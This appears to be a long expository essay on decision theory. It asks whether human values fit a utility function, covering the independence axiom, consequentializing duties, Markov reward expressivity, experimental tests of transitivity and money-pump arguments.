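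This argument shows that prizes can't combine the way shoes do, but it leaves open whether a person may care about features of the whole lottery, such as how bad its worst result is. A separate argument concerns what happens when she learns the result in stages. Suppose the organisers first announce only whether the winning ticket is among tickets 12–100. If it isn't, she faces the same choice in both problems, between a certain $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Taking the million would mean abandoning her plan to choose D, and gambling would mean abandoning her plan to choose A. With the numbers in Buchak's example she would gamble, because the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the million is worth 1.

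*On The Independence Axiom* cites a general result of this kind from Peter Hammond (1988), who showed that anyone who carries out her plans, and at each stage considers only what can still happen, must satisfy independence. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) uses choices made in stages to argue that the Allais preferences are irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends independence by showing how a person who violates it can end up paying for nothing.

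One reply is to make a plan and stick to it, which Edward McClennen called resolute choice. The LessWrong essay defends this as a way to reject independence without becoming exploitable. But a resolute person sometimes has to act against what she would prefer if she considered only the possibilities still open to her. People do this whenever they keep a burdensome commitment, so it isn't obviously irrational, but she needs a reason to let prizes she can no longer win affect her choice.

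Those who reject independence also give arguments for their own view. According to *A Million for Sure*, Allais thought that people accepted the axiom because "they do not realize all the implications". He also thought that security matters most close to certainty. Buchak argues that a person may reasonably give more weight to worse outcomes. She notes that people tend to keep their Allais preferences after hearing the argument against them, but tend to give up intransitive ones.

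Expected utility theory also has trouble explaining ordinary caution about small bets. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if an expected utility maximiser would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. The theory can explain her caution only by making each extra dollar worth less to her than the last, and over large sums this effect compounds until no prize can offset the risk of losing $1,000.

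James Joyce disputes Buchak's account and attributes the Allais choices to two irrational habits, overvaluing losses and letting the description of a problem determine what counts as a loss. There is little evidence to decide between the two explanations. Of the seven subjects in Oliver's study who explained both choices, two gave reasons that fit Buchak's account, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's, and three mixed them. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object that receiving $1 million is a gamble, since nobody knows how the money will affect their life. When they built a realistic amount of this uncertainty into Buchak's example, risk functions of the form r(p) = pˣ no longer produced the Allais choices. Buchak replies that other plausible assumptions about the uncertainty restore them, and that people in a thought experiment treat the money as the final outcome.

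Violating independence therefore has a drawback when choices come in stages. Whether it is irrational depends on whether a person can rationally stick to a plan because of outcomes that are no longer possible, and completeness and transitivity do not settle that question.

### How much the slogan leaves out

The standard reply mentions only completeness and transitivity, which are conditions on order. Fishburn (1968), in *Utility Theory*, separates these from "Archimedean" conditions such as continuity and from independence conditions, which give utilities properties beyond order. When Nadia says she would move at a 3/4 chance of good health, these extra conditions let expected utility theory fix her preference between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over those three outcomes. With a hundred outcomes, 98 such answers would fix all her preferences between lotteries, once the best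 and worst outcomes have their scores. With completeness and transitivity alone, her answer would settle very little. She could even prefer a 60% chance of good health to an 80% chance.

Completeness also becomes more demanding. Nadia's four outcomes gave her only six pairs to compare, but now she has to be able to compare any two lotteries over those outcomes, whatever the probabilities.

In real life, nobody tells her the probability of heart trouble. Savage's 1954 theorem derives a person's probabilities as well as her utilities from her preferences, but it needs further axioms and a much larger set of options. She must rank every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including ones she could never choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

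So even if someone's values form a complete and transitive ranking, it doesn't follow that she maximises expected utility, or that she ought to. A person who makes the Allais choices can have a utility function that covers every lottery she will ever face, but no way of scoring the prizes has her always picking the lottery with the highest average score.

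## Can a utility function include promises, duties, fairness and context?

Defenders of utility functions answer many objections by adding whatever seemed to be missing to the description of the outcome, just as they can answer the Allais choices by re-describing the prizes. This works for promises, duties, fairness and context. But the more freely people may re-describe outcomes, the less it means to say that someone has a utility function.

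### Final states and whole histories

Shortly before Nadia's aunt died, Nadia promised her in private that the aunt's piano would go to the local school. The local church wants the piano just as much, and Nadia would be indifferent between the two if she had made no promise. She prefers the school because of the promise, and would prefer the church if she had promised the piano to the church instead.

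Suppose a utility function scores only final states, here where the piano ends up. Nadia's actual preference requires u(school) > u(church). If she had made the other promise, her preference would have required the reverse, so no function of final states fits both preferences. A function of whole histories can fit both by giving 1 to the two histories in which she keeps her word and 0 to the two in which she breaks it.

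Counting Nadia's memory of what she promised as part of the final state would make the two cases differ, but it wouldn't explain why keeping the promise matters to her. If the memory were the only difference that mattered, a pill that made her forget the promise would be as good as keeping it, and she doesn't believe that.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now usually take the outcome of an act to include everything that would be the case if someone performed it, not just what the act causes. On this reading, the fact that an act breaks a promise is part of its outcome.

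### A polite guest, a fair coin and a forbidden killing

In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest takes the smaller of two apples out of politeness. When the host adds a third apple, larger than both, she takes the medium one, which she left before. Her choice between the small and medium apples has reversed, so no function that scores only the apples can represent her preferences. Economists call this menu dependence, because her choice between two options depends on what else is on offer.

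The guest isn't being fickle. She wants the biggest apple she can have without taking the biggest in the bowl. Her outcomes need to record which apple she eats and whether she left a larger one:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Medium apple, left a larger one | 3 |
| Small apple, left a larger one | 2 |
| Large apple, took the largest | 1 |
| Medium apple, took the largest | 0 |

In the bowl of two, the small apple gives her a utility of 2 and the medium one gives her 0, so she takes the small one. In the bowl of three, the small, medium and large apples give her 2, 3 and 1, so she takes the medium one. Sen used cases like this to argue that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to do.

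In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond pointed out that fairness can conflict with expected utility. Suppose a doctor has one kidney and two patients, Ana and Ben, who need it equally. The doctor is indifferent between giving it to Ana and giving it to Ben, but would rather toss a coin, because a toss gives both of them a chance. This preference violates independence. If giving the kidney to either patient has a utility of 1, the toss has an expected utility of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1, the same as choosing Ana.

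The doctor's preference for tossing a coin is consistent with expected utility theory if the outcomes record how the patient got the kidney. If winning it in a fair toss has a utility of 1 and getting it by the doctor's choice has a utility of 0.8, tossing has the higher expected utility. This also explains why the doctor tosses only once. If outcomes recorded only who gets the kidney, a doctor whose coin had just favoured Ana would face the original choice again, and would again prefer to toss. When outcomes also record the toss, giving Ana the kidney she has won already has a utility of 1, so another toss would add nothing.

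However, this solution fits badly with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, because the doctor would have to rank even a lottery that yields "Ana wins the kidney in a fair toss" for certain. Such a lottery is impossible, because a toss that Ana is certain to win isn't fair.

Duties can depend on who performs an act. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) discusses someone who can stop another person from killing two innocent people only by killing one innocent person herself. Many people believe that she must not. Giving every killing the same low score can't express this belief, because two killings would score worse than one, and under that scoring she ought to kill.

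If Omar faces this choice, his utility function can represent the duty by ranking "someone else kills two" above "I kill one". A bystander might rank the same two events the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this difference to people's special responsibility for their own actions. For the same reason, a man may think he should keep his own promise even if breaking it would stop two others from breaking theirs. Omar's function therefore has to record who does the killing, and two people who accept the same duty will have different functions.

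### Turning duties into rankings

Philosophers call this kind of translation consequentializing. The relevant version of consequentialism holds that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. To consequentialize a rival theory, philosophers look for a ranking of outcomes under which the same acts are right. The simplest way is to rank the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids.

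People translate duties into a ranking for different reasons. Some find consequentialism compelling but can't accept utilitarian verdicts, such as that killing an innocent person is permissible if it slightly increases total pleasure. James Dreier wants to show that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are the same view written in two ways, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar wants a ranking so that he can use decision theory to work out what duties require when the facts are uncertain.

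Critics object that the translation gets the explanation backwards. W. D. Ross held that broken promises are bad only because it is wrong to break a promise. Christopher Howard argues that the reason not to kill the one is the victim's value, and that a preference for keeping one's own hands clean is self-indulgent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that respect for the victim could be what makes the preference appropriate. This dispute matters much more for moral theory than for utility functions, because a function records Omar's ranking whatever explains it.

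A more serious problem is that some moral views have no suitable ranking at all. Brown proves that a moral theory fits a single complete and transitive ranking of outcomes if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: if two people face the same options, the same ones are right for both.
- No moral dilemmas: every choice includes at least one right option.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right in any choice that also includes x.

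Omar's duty violates agent neutrality, so there is no single "good" that he and the bystander both ought to maximise. Omar can still have a utility function, because it only has to represent his own ranking.

The ban on dilemmas does constrain Omar. Among finitely many options, at least one always has the highest utility. If he believes that violating a right is always wrong and that rights sometimes conflict, he will face choices in which every option is wrong, and no utility function can represent that. One proposed repair is to rank the options in a circle, so that each is worse than some other, but no utility function can represent a circular ranking either. Dreier denies that a plausible theory would contain dilemmas.

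Dominance rules out settling for what is good enough. In Brown's example, an option is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If an option that produces 60 replaces the one that produces 120, the threshold falls to 80, so 100 and 80 are both right.

The polite guest's choices also violate dominance, and mentioning the menu in the outcomes solved that problem. Including the full list of alternatives in each outcome could solve this one. Brown objects that many rankings would then fit equally well, because outcomes with different lists are never options in the same choice, so their relative order could change without changing any verdict. The guest's table avoids this problem because it includes only one feature of the menu. "Small apple, left a larger one" is the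 same outcome in both bowls, so her choices from one bowl can still conflict with her choices from the other.

### How finely may we divide outcomes?

If there is no limit on what an outcome may include, every possible way of behaving maximises some utility function. We could list what Nadia would do in every possible situation, however erratic, then assign a utility of 1 to any history in which she always does what the list says and 0 to all others. Her behaviour would always maximise this function. The same construction works for a creature that merely twitches, an example from AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

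AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this point to argue against the idea that highly intelligent machines must pursue goals because their choices will be coherent. If twitching counts as maximising utility, then maximising utility doesn't show that a machine has goals. AI Impacts accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function but argues that coherence still pushes agents towards pursuing goals.

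The theorems remain true, and if we fix the outcomes in advance, many preferences have no utility function. But we can always redefine the outcomes afterwards. John Broome illustrates this in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with a man called Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Sightseeing bores him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing.

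Mamou (2018) explains in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that the circle disappears if staying at home counts as two outcomes. Maurice then ranks staying at home when he could have gone to Rome first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. But if anyone may split outcomes this way whenever they want, transitivity rules out nothing. Broome calls this the emptiness problem.

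Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is rational to mind being a coward, Maurice has four outcomes and a consistent ranking; otherwise, he has three outcomes and his preferences are circular. The same rule allows the guest to distinguish between leaving a larger apple and taking the largest. Someone who preferred the medium apple only on Tuesdays would need to give a reason why the day mattered.

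The rule makes transitivity meaningful again, but one can no longer tell whether a ranking is consistent without first deciding what it is rational to care about. This is a problem for the many decision theorists who believe that reason requires only consistency and leaves people free to want what they like. Broome concludes that their position is untenable, while Mamou argues that a moderate version is defensible.

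We can also restrict how outcomes are described without judging what people ought to care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests balancing how well a description fits a person's attitudes against how simple it is. "One point for a win, half for a draw" is a short description of a chess player's utility that helps to predict her moves in positions she has never faced. "One point for each move she actually makes" fits her games perfectly but predicts nothing until she has moved. The guest's re-description does well on this test, since it suggests that she will leave the largest slice of cake too.

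Another check is to ask the person whether the difference mattered to them. Savage, for example, took back his Allais choices, although he could have defended them by saying that regret made the prizes different. The requirement of consistency has some force as long as people sometimes concede that a difference did not matter to them.

Others accept that the theory is empty in this way but see no harm in it. They treat expected utility theory as a way of organising a description of someone's beliefs and desires, rather than a test anyone can pass or fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates this view with Francesco Guala. This is a respectable use for a theory, but it makes the standard reply to the complexity objection much weaker, because a utility function of this kind could represent a coin or a rock as well as a person.

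### Rewards for single steps

Engineers face the same question about inputs in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A standard reward function, called a Markov reward, scores each step using only the current state, the action taken and the state that follows. The program's total reward is the sum of these scores, usually with less weight on later ones. Markov rewards are popular partly because, as *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes, they suit dynamic programming, a method that solves long planning problems one step at a time.

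According to the "reward hypothesis", maximising total reward can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that Markov rewards can't always do this. One example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. If the state records only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

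A variant of another of their examples shows what goes wrong. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms, whatever it does, and should paint one red and the other blue, in either order. Its total is the reward for the colour of the first room plus the reward for the colour of the second. The totals for red–blue and blue–red together include each of the four possible rewards once, as do the totals for red–red and blue–blue, so both pairs have the same sum. If both acceptable plans score 10, the two unacceptable plans also add up to 20, so at least one of them scores 10 or more.

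A utility function over whole histories only has to assign 1 to histories where the colours differ and 0 to those where they match. A Markov reward could do the same if the state included the first room's colour, but the designer would have to know in advance to include it.

It would also be easy to reward red–blue alone. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that one can reward any single fixed policy by giving +1 for the action it prescribes and −1 for every other action. The same method made Nadia's erratic behaviour optimal. Rewards can fail when a goal allows several options and the right choice in one place depends on what happened in another.

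Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward function, so the problem is not limited to contrived examples. Some tasks had a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that worked in all of them.

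Bowling and colleagues identified the exact conditions in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). Given some assumptions about how to interpret the hypothesis, a Markov reward can represent a set of preferences if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. The fifth axiom concerns an event t that comes before either of two possible continuations, A and B. In terms of utility, it requires

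u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ is a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on t. An earlier event can thus shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't create a difference or reverse one.

A promise creates a difference between the two sides. Without one, Nadia is indifferent between giving the piano to the school and giving it to the church, so the right-hand side is zero. After she promises it to the school, she prefers the school, so the left-hand side is positive. No Markov reward can represent her preferences unless the state includes a record of the promise.

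The other four axioms exclude further goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists goals that a person can't compare with each other, and attitudes to risk like those behind the Allais choices. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out when Markov rewards can express three kinds of task, including "modal" tasks, which depend on what could happen as well as what does. The doctor's concern that Ben should have had a chance is modal.

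These results show the limits of building a utility function by adding up scores for single steps. Nadia and the doctor could still each have a utility function over whole histories.

### Does the function have to be computable?

Defining utility over whole histories is difficult because they contain far more than anyone could examine. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski criticises a view he calls reductive utility, in which a utility function takes a complete physical description of the universe as its input and a computer could calculate its value to any desired accuracy. If the description mentions only particles, the function has to specify which arrangements of them amount to beauty or consciousness, and it would have to do the same for promises.

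Demski's argument against computability uses a button that someone may press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, no matter when, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write each history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day she presses the button and a 0 on every other day. This is a simple preference, but no program can compute its utility function:

1. Give the program the string that is all zeros. To be of any use, it must eventually stop and print a number close to −10.
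2. When it stops, it has read only finitely many digits, say the first thousand.
3. Now give it a string with a thousand zeros followed by a 1. It reads the same digits and prints the same number, but the correct answer is 10.

Demski recommends a theory developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which assigns values directly to propositions such as "Nadia keeps her promise", without needing to score complete histories first. The main requirement is that a proposition's value is the average value of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true.

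Suppose the person with the button thinks there is a 10% chance that she will never press it. The situation is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. Suppose also that she gives a 45% chance to pressing it on the first day, 22.5% to the second, and so on, halving each time. After three days without a press, the chance that she ever will has fallen to about 53%, and the value to about 0.6. She can keep updating this number with simple arithmetic, even though no program could compute the utility function on complete histories. (She would of course do best to press the button at once.)

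Jeffrey's theory also helps the doctor because it requires preferences only between propositions that the person considers possible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The doctor therefore doesn't have to rank a fair toss that Ana is certain to win. The tradeoff is that the numbers are less definite, since two probability assignments can fit the same preferences but differ on which of two propositions is more likely.

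A reviewer of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and shows that Jeffrey's approach doesn't always make them manageable. For example, suppose someone picks a computer program at random and presses a button if and when it halts. A computer can easily simulate what happens each day, but no computer can calculate the probability that the button is ever pressed. The value of the situation, which depends on whether the button is pressed, is therefore uncomputable too.

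Demski later wrote that the post had combined separate points for illustration. Assigning values to propositions doesn't require any view about computability, and this part of the proposal seems more relevant to human values. Nadia can care about keeping her promise without comparing any two complete histories of the universe. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

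## Do people's values go round in circles?

If Nadia prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, she can't have a utility function, no matter how finely she describes her outcomes. Such a cycle can come from a reasonable-looking way of weighing several values at once, even though it sounds like a simple mistake.

### A majority vote among values

Suppose Nadia has job offers from a laboratory, a bank and a school. She scores each for her career, her family life and her health:

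| | Laboratory | Bank | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Family | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Health | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose a woman is choosing between jobs at a laboratory, a bank and a school. She compares them two at a time on career, family and health, and prefers the job that is better on at least two of these. The laboratory beats the bank on career and health, the bank beats the school on career and family, and the school beats the laboratory on family and health. Her preferences run in a circle, even though her ranking for each consideration is transitive.

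This pattern is called Condorcet's paradox, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied it in voting, where three voters take the place of the three considerations. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, uses these numbers to dispute a popular explanation of why "better than" seems transitive. The philosopher Larry Temkin holds that transitivity follows if a thing's value depends only on its own features. On this view, a cycle requires values that change with the comparison. But in Nadia's case the laboratory's value is (10, 0, 1) whatever she compares it with, and each consideration always has one vote. Temkin's explanation works only if overall values can also be ranked in order, as numbers can, which someone who doubts that a utility function exists would deny.

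Muñoz doesn't recommend majority rule, because it ignores the size of the differences. The laboratory would still lose to the school even with a career score of ten million. Adding the scores gives totals of 11, 7 and 3, and the cycle disappears. Muñoz asks whether any rule differs enough from addition to allow cycles but is less crude than majority rule.

The psychologist Amos Tversky had already described a family of such rules in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). In his model, people compare two options one consideration at a time, weigh each difference, and add up the results. Suppose large gaps matter disproportionately to Nadia, so she squares each difference and keeps its sign. Three more jobs, X, Y and Z, score (3, 1, 0), (0, 3, 2) and (2, 0, 4).

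- X against Y: the differences are 3, −2 and −2, which give 9 − 4 − 4 = 1, so she prefers X.
- Y against Z: the differences are −2, 3 and −2, which give −4 + 9 − 4 = 1, so she prefers Y.
- Z against X: the differences are −1, −1 and 4, which give −1 − 1 + 16 = 14, so she prefers Z.

Her preferences again form a cycle, although she took account of every consideration and the size of every gap. Tversky proved that with three or more considerations that vary continuously, a rule of this kind avoids cycles only if it weighs every gap in proportion to its size. That amounts to giving each job a total score and comparing the totals.

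### Can "better than" go in a circle?

Temkin thinks that some circular judgments may be correct. One of his examples, which Muñoz discusses, is a choice between no fireplace, a fireplace for $800 and a more comfortable one for $1,100. The extra comfort seems worth another $300, and the cheaper fireplace seems worth $800, but $1,100 seems too much to pay for any fireplace. Temkin makes similar arguments about a series of pains, from short and intense to long and dull, and about populations.

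His explanation is that different things matter in different comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three cars. Someone might focus mainly on speed when comparing A with B, safety when comparing B with C, and beauty when comparing A with C. If so, her first two judgments give her no reason to expect any particular result from the third.

John Broome, who proposed the rule for telling Maurice's outcomes apart, replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than". He argues that a fully described option can't become more or less desirable merely because of what we compare it with. If the comparison does affect the option, the description should mention it, so Broome concludes that transitivity still holds.

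Muñoz's table shows that constant values are not enough to guarantee this. Broome can still say that majority rule doesn't measure betterness. But even if he is right about what "better" means, it follows only that circular judgments of betterness can't all be true. People might hold them anyway, just as they hold other inconsistent beliefs.

*Intransitivity Is Invisible*, a blog post replying to Temkin's book, doubts that intuitions could ever reveal a real cycle in moral value. If one in a million people who look at clouds think they see an alien spaceship, their reports can't tell us whether one in a billion really does. Moral intuitions also vary with the person, the moment and the wording of the question, so they are too noisy to reveal fine detail. This is a good reason not to infer moral truths from a few puzzling cases. But a person's utility function has to match her preferences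 whether or not they track moral truth, and psychologists can test those preferences for cycles.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky set out to produce cycles in the laboratory with five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

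Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore these differences and choose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the table, but to choose the better chance when comparing a and e.

Tversky ran a preliminary session with 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair 20 times. One subject picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but picked e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight subjects had cycles in their majority choices, and five of these cases were statistically significant in Tversky's tests.

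In another experiment, students chose between college applicants with different scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students and designed the applicants for each student around how large a difference in intellectual ability that student tended to ignore. About 31% of the triples of choices were circular, compared with 20% under the best-fitting transitive model. None of the students noticed that their choices were circular. When one was shown his cycles, he said he must have made a mistake, but he also called the rule behind them "a reasonable way to make choices".

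Tversky thought the same thing happens outside the laboratory. A customer plans to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. Power steering adds $78, a radio $47 and power brakes $64, and each seems trivial next to the price of the car. A few more extras bring the price to $2,593, and the customer decides he would rather have the simplest car after all. Tversky doubted that this way of choosing is irrational. Ignoring small differences saves effort and usually leads to a good choice, and he had designed his gambles to exploit the exceptions.

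### When changing preferences look like a cycle

Someone who picks a over b 75% of the time either has no fixed ranking or sometimes makes errors in applying it. Any test of transitivity therefore needs an assumption about why choices vary. Tversky treated the option a person picked more than half the time as the one she preferred, and required these majority preferences to be transitive. This condition, called weak stochastic transitivity, suits a person who has a single ranking and sometimes makes random errors.

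It can mislead us about someone whose ranking changes. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times each. Her choices look circular, but she always picks the nearer place. She teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, so the order of the places by distance changes with the day. Her choices have the same structure as Nadia's job offers, with days in place of considerations.

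Regenwetter and colleagues use a mixture model, which assumes that a person has a transitive ranking at every moment but not always the same one. This model still rules out some patterns. If she ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time, both must be true at least 80% of the time, and whenever both are true she also ranks A above C. Writing P(A, B) for the proportion of times she picks A over B, the model requires

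P(A, C) ≥ P(A, B) + P(B, C) − 1.

The adviser meets this condition exactly, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. Tversky's subject with the 85% reversal falls short of it. He picked a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85% of the time, so he should have picked a over e at least 30% of the time, or 6 times in 20, but he did so only 3 times. A shortfall of this size could easily be due to chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all such conditions together, six of Tversky's eight subjects fell outside the model's limits, but only one of these violations was statistically significant. They also point out that in 1985 Iverson and Falmagne corrected the statistics of Tversky's own test and found only one significant violation.

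They then ran a new experiment with 18 people, without selecting those prone to cycles. It included Tversky's gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation, a set of gambles with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as coffees and movie rentals. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices, both from the same person, violated the model significantly, which is about as many as chance alone could produce.

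Counting cycles is a poor substitute for such tests. In a ranking of items numbered 0 to 101, reversing the comparison between items 0 and 2 creates one three-item cycle, while reversing the one between items 0 and 101 creates a hundred. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, criticised a brain study for classifying people by a numerical index of intransitivity that was not based on a model of choice.

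Researchers still disagree about Tversky's result. *Risky decision making* lists several failed attempts to replicate it, but Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. Part of the disagreement is about which test to use, since choices like the adviser's fail Tversky's test but pass the mixture test.

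The mixture test can also miss real cycles. Someone who follows a cycle in one direction half the time and in reverse the other half would choose each option in a pair half the time and pass the test. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data. The model also assumes that people draw a new ranking for each choice, and Birnbaum (2011) contrasts it with a rival approach in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. The evidence for stable cycles is weak, but nobody has shown that they never occur.

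Even if the mixture model is right, it gives only limited support to the claim that people have utility functions. The adviser ranks meeting places differently each day, so no single function of places fits her choices. A single function does fit them if the outcomes include how far she has to walk. But when nobody knows why a person's ranking changes, we don't know what to add to the outcomes.

### Consistency in moral judgments

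Choices between small gambles may reveal little about what people value most deeply. In *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, Schmidt and Stolpe (2011) asked people to choose between states of health, in an experiment that allowed for errors. They found no substantial or systematic violations of transitivity.

In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2024), Regenwetter and others tested whether people's moral preferences are transitive. The choices of all 28 participants were consistent both with a single transitive ranking plus random errors and with transitive rankings that vary. But the single-ranking model performed poorly when it allowed only a low rate of error. Overall, the statistical comparison favoured varying rankings, so the participants' moral preferences seemed to be transitive but not fixed.

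*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) studied a much larger group, 1,745 American adults. Participants imagined a war that one country was certain to win. Bombing would end it sooner, killing civilians but saving a larger number of soldiers. In one version, six million soldiers would die without bombing, and killing four million civilians would save nearly all of them. Participants saw 21 versions with different numbers and, for each one, chose the combination of deaths that felt morally right.

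The test was the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. If someone's choices reveal that x is at least as good as y, directly or through a chain of other choices, then no choice may reveal that y is strictly better than x. Two versions of the dilemma show how a person could violate it:

1. In one version, she spares two million civilians and saves no soldiers, when she could have spared one million civilians and saved three million soldiers.
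2. In another, she spares one million civilians and saves two million soldiers, when she could have spared two million civilians and saved no soldiers.

Her choice in the first version implies that sparing two million civilians is at least as right as sparing one million and saving three million soldiers. Assuming it is better to save more soldiers, sparing two million civilians must then be better than sparing one million and saving only two million soldiers. Her other choice implies the opposite.

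A participant could make up to 152 violations, and random answers typically produced 61. When neither the soldiers nor the civilians had wanted the war, 71% of participants made none. Some of them managed this easily by always sparing every civilian or always saving the most lives. But among participants who chose at least one compromise, 59% made no violations and 92% made seven or fewer. By comparison, only 39% of simulated people who were consistent except for one random slip made no violations.

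This is good evidence that people can weigh two moral goods consistently, even when they feel torn between them. But it is a limited test of human values in general, because majority rule can't produce a cycle with only two considerations, and numbers of lives are easier to trade off than honesty and health.

Participants answered the 21 versions again after learning that the civilians had supported the war or that the soldiers had volunteered. About 78% changed some of their judgments, but most of these people remained consistent within each set. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind constructs a temporary "rightness function" for each situation. A single utility function could still cover both situations if its outcomes included who had volunteered, just as Nadia's outcomes included her promise.

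Other changes are harder to accommodate. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that moral judgments can fully reverse when people respond to a different kind of task. One could add the task to the description of the outcome, but few people would say that how they were asked affects which act is right.

### The money pump

Most decision theorists regard circular preferences as irrational, even if they come from a sensible shortcut. The best-known argument for this view is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person worse off by her own preferences. Tversky's subject with the 85% reversal usually picked a over c, c over e, and e over a. Suppose someone firmly holds these preferences and owns a ticket for gamble e.

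1. A dealer offers her c in exchange for e and one cent. She prefers c, so she accepts.
2. The dealer offers her a in exchange for c and one cent. She prefers a, so she accepts.
3. The dealer offers her e in exchange for a and one cent. She prefers e, so she accepts.

She now owns the ticket she started with and has three cents less. The dealer can begin again.

The argument assumes that she prefers each new ticket by enough to pay for it. This is plausible for strict preferences if the payment can be as small as we like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in which she pays only once and makes the other trades for free, because she considers each new option at least as good as the one she has. That version would also work against Fishburn's coffee drinker, who can't taste the difference one grain of sugar makes. She would accept a thousand swaps, each adding a grain,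 and then pay to get her black coffee back. But indifference doesn't require her to swap, so she can avoid the loss by keeping the coffee she has.

It also assumes her preferences stay the same throughout. The adviser might pay to move Monday's meeting to one place and Wednesday's to another, but each move would shorten her walk. A person who has changed her mind may regret what she paid, but her preferences at any one time need not be circular.

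A more serious weakness is that the argument assumes she doesn't look ahead. Suppose she knows the three offers are coming and that refusing one ends the series. She can see that if she accepts the second offer and gets a, she will then trade it for e and end up three cents poorer. She would rather keep c and be one cent poorer, so she accepts only the first offer and ends up with a ticket she likes better than the one she had.

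However, the dealer can design a different series that catches her even if she looks ahead:

1. She can pay one cent for a and stop, or continue for free.
2. If she continues, she can take c and stop, or continue again.
3. If she continues again, she chooses between e and a, both free.

She knows that she would choose e at the end, since she prefers it to a. At the second stage she would be choosing between c and e, and would take c. So her first choice is really between c and a minus one cent. She prefers a minus one cent, so she pays, although she could have had a for free by continuing twice and then choosing it.

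She could save the cent through resolute choice, McClennen's remedy for people who violate independence, but she would then have to take ticket a at the last stage although she prefers ticket e. She could also protect her money by refusing to deal with anyone who makes such offers. Her preferences still wouldn't help her choose when all three tickets are free, because whichever she takes, she would rather have another.

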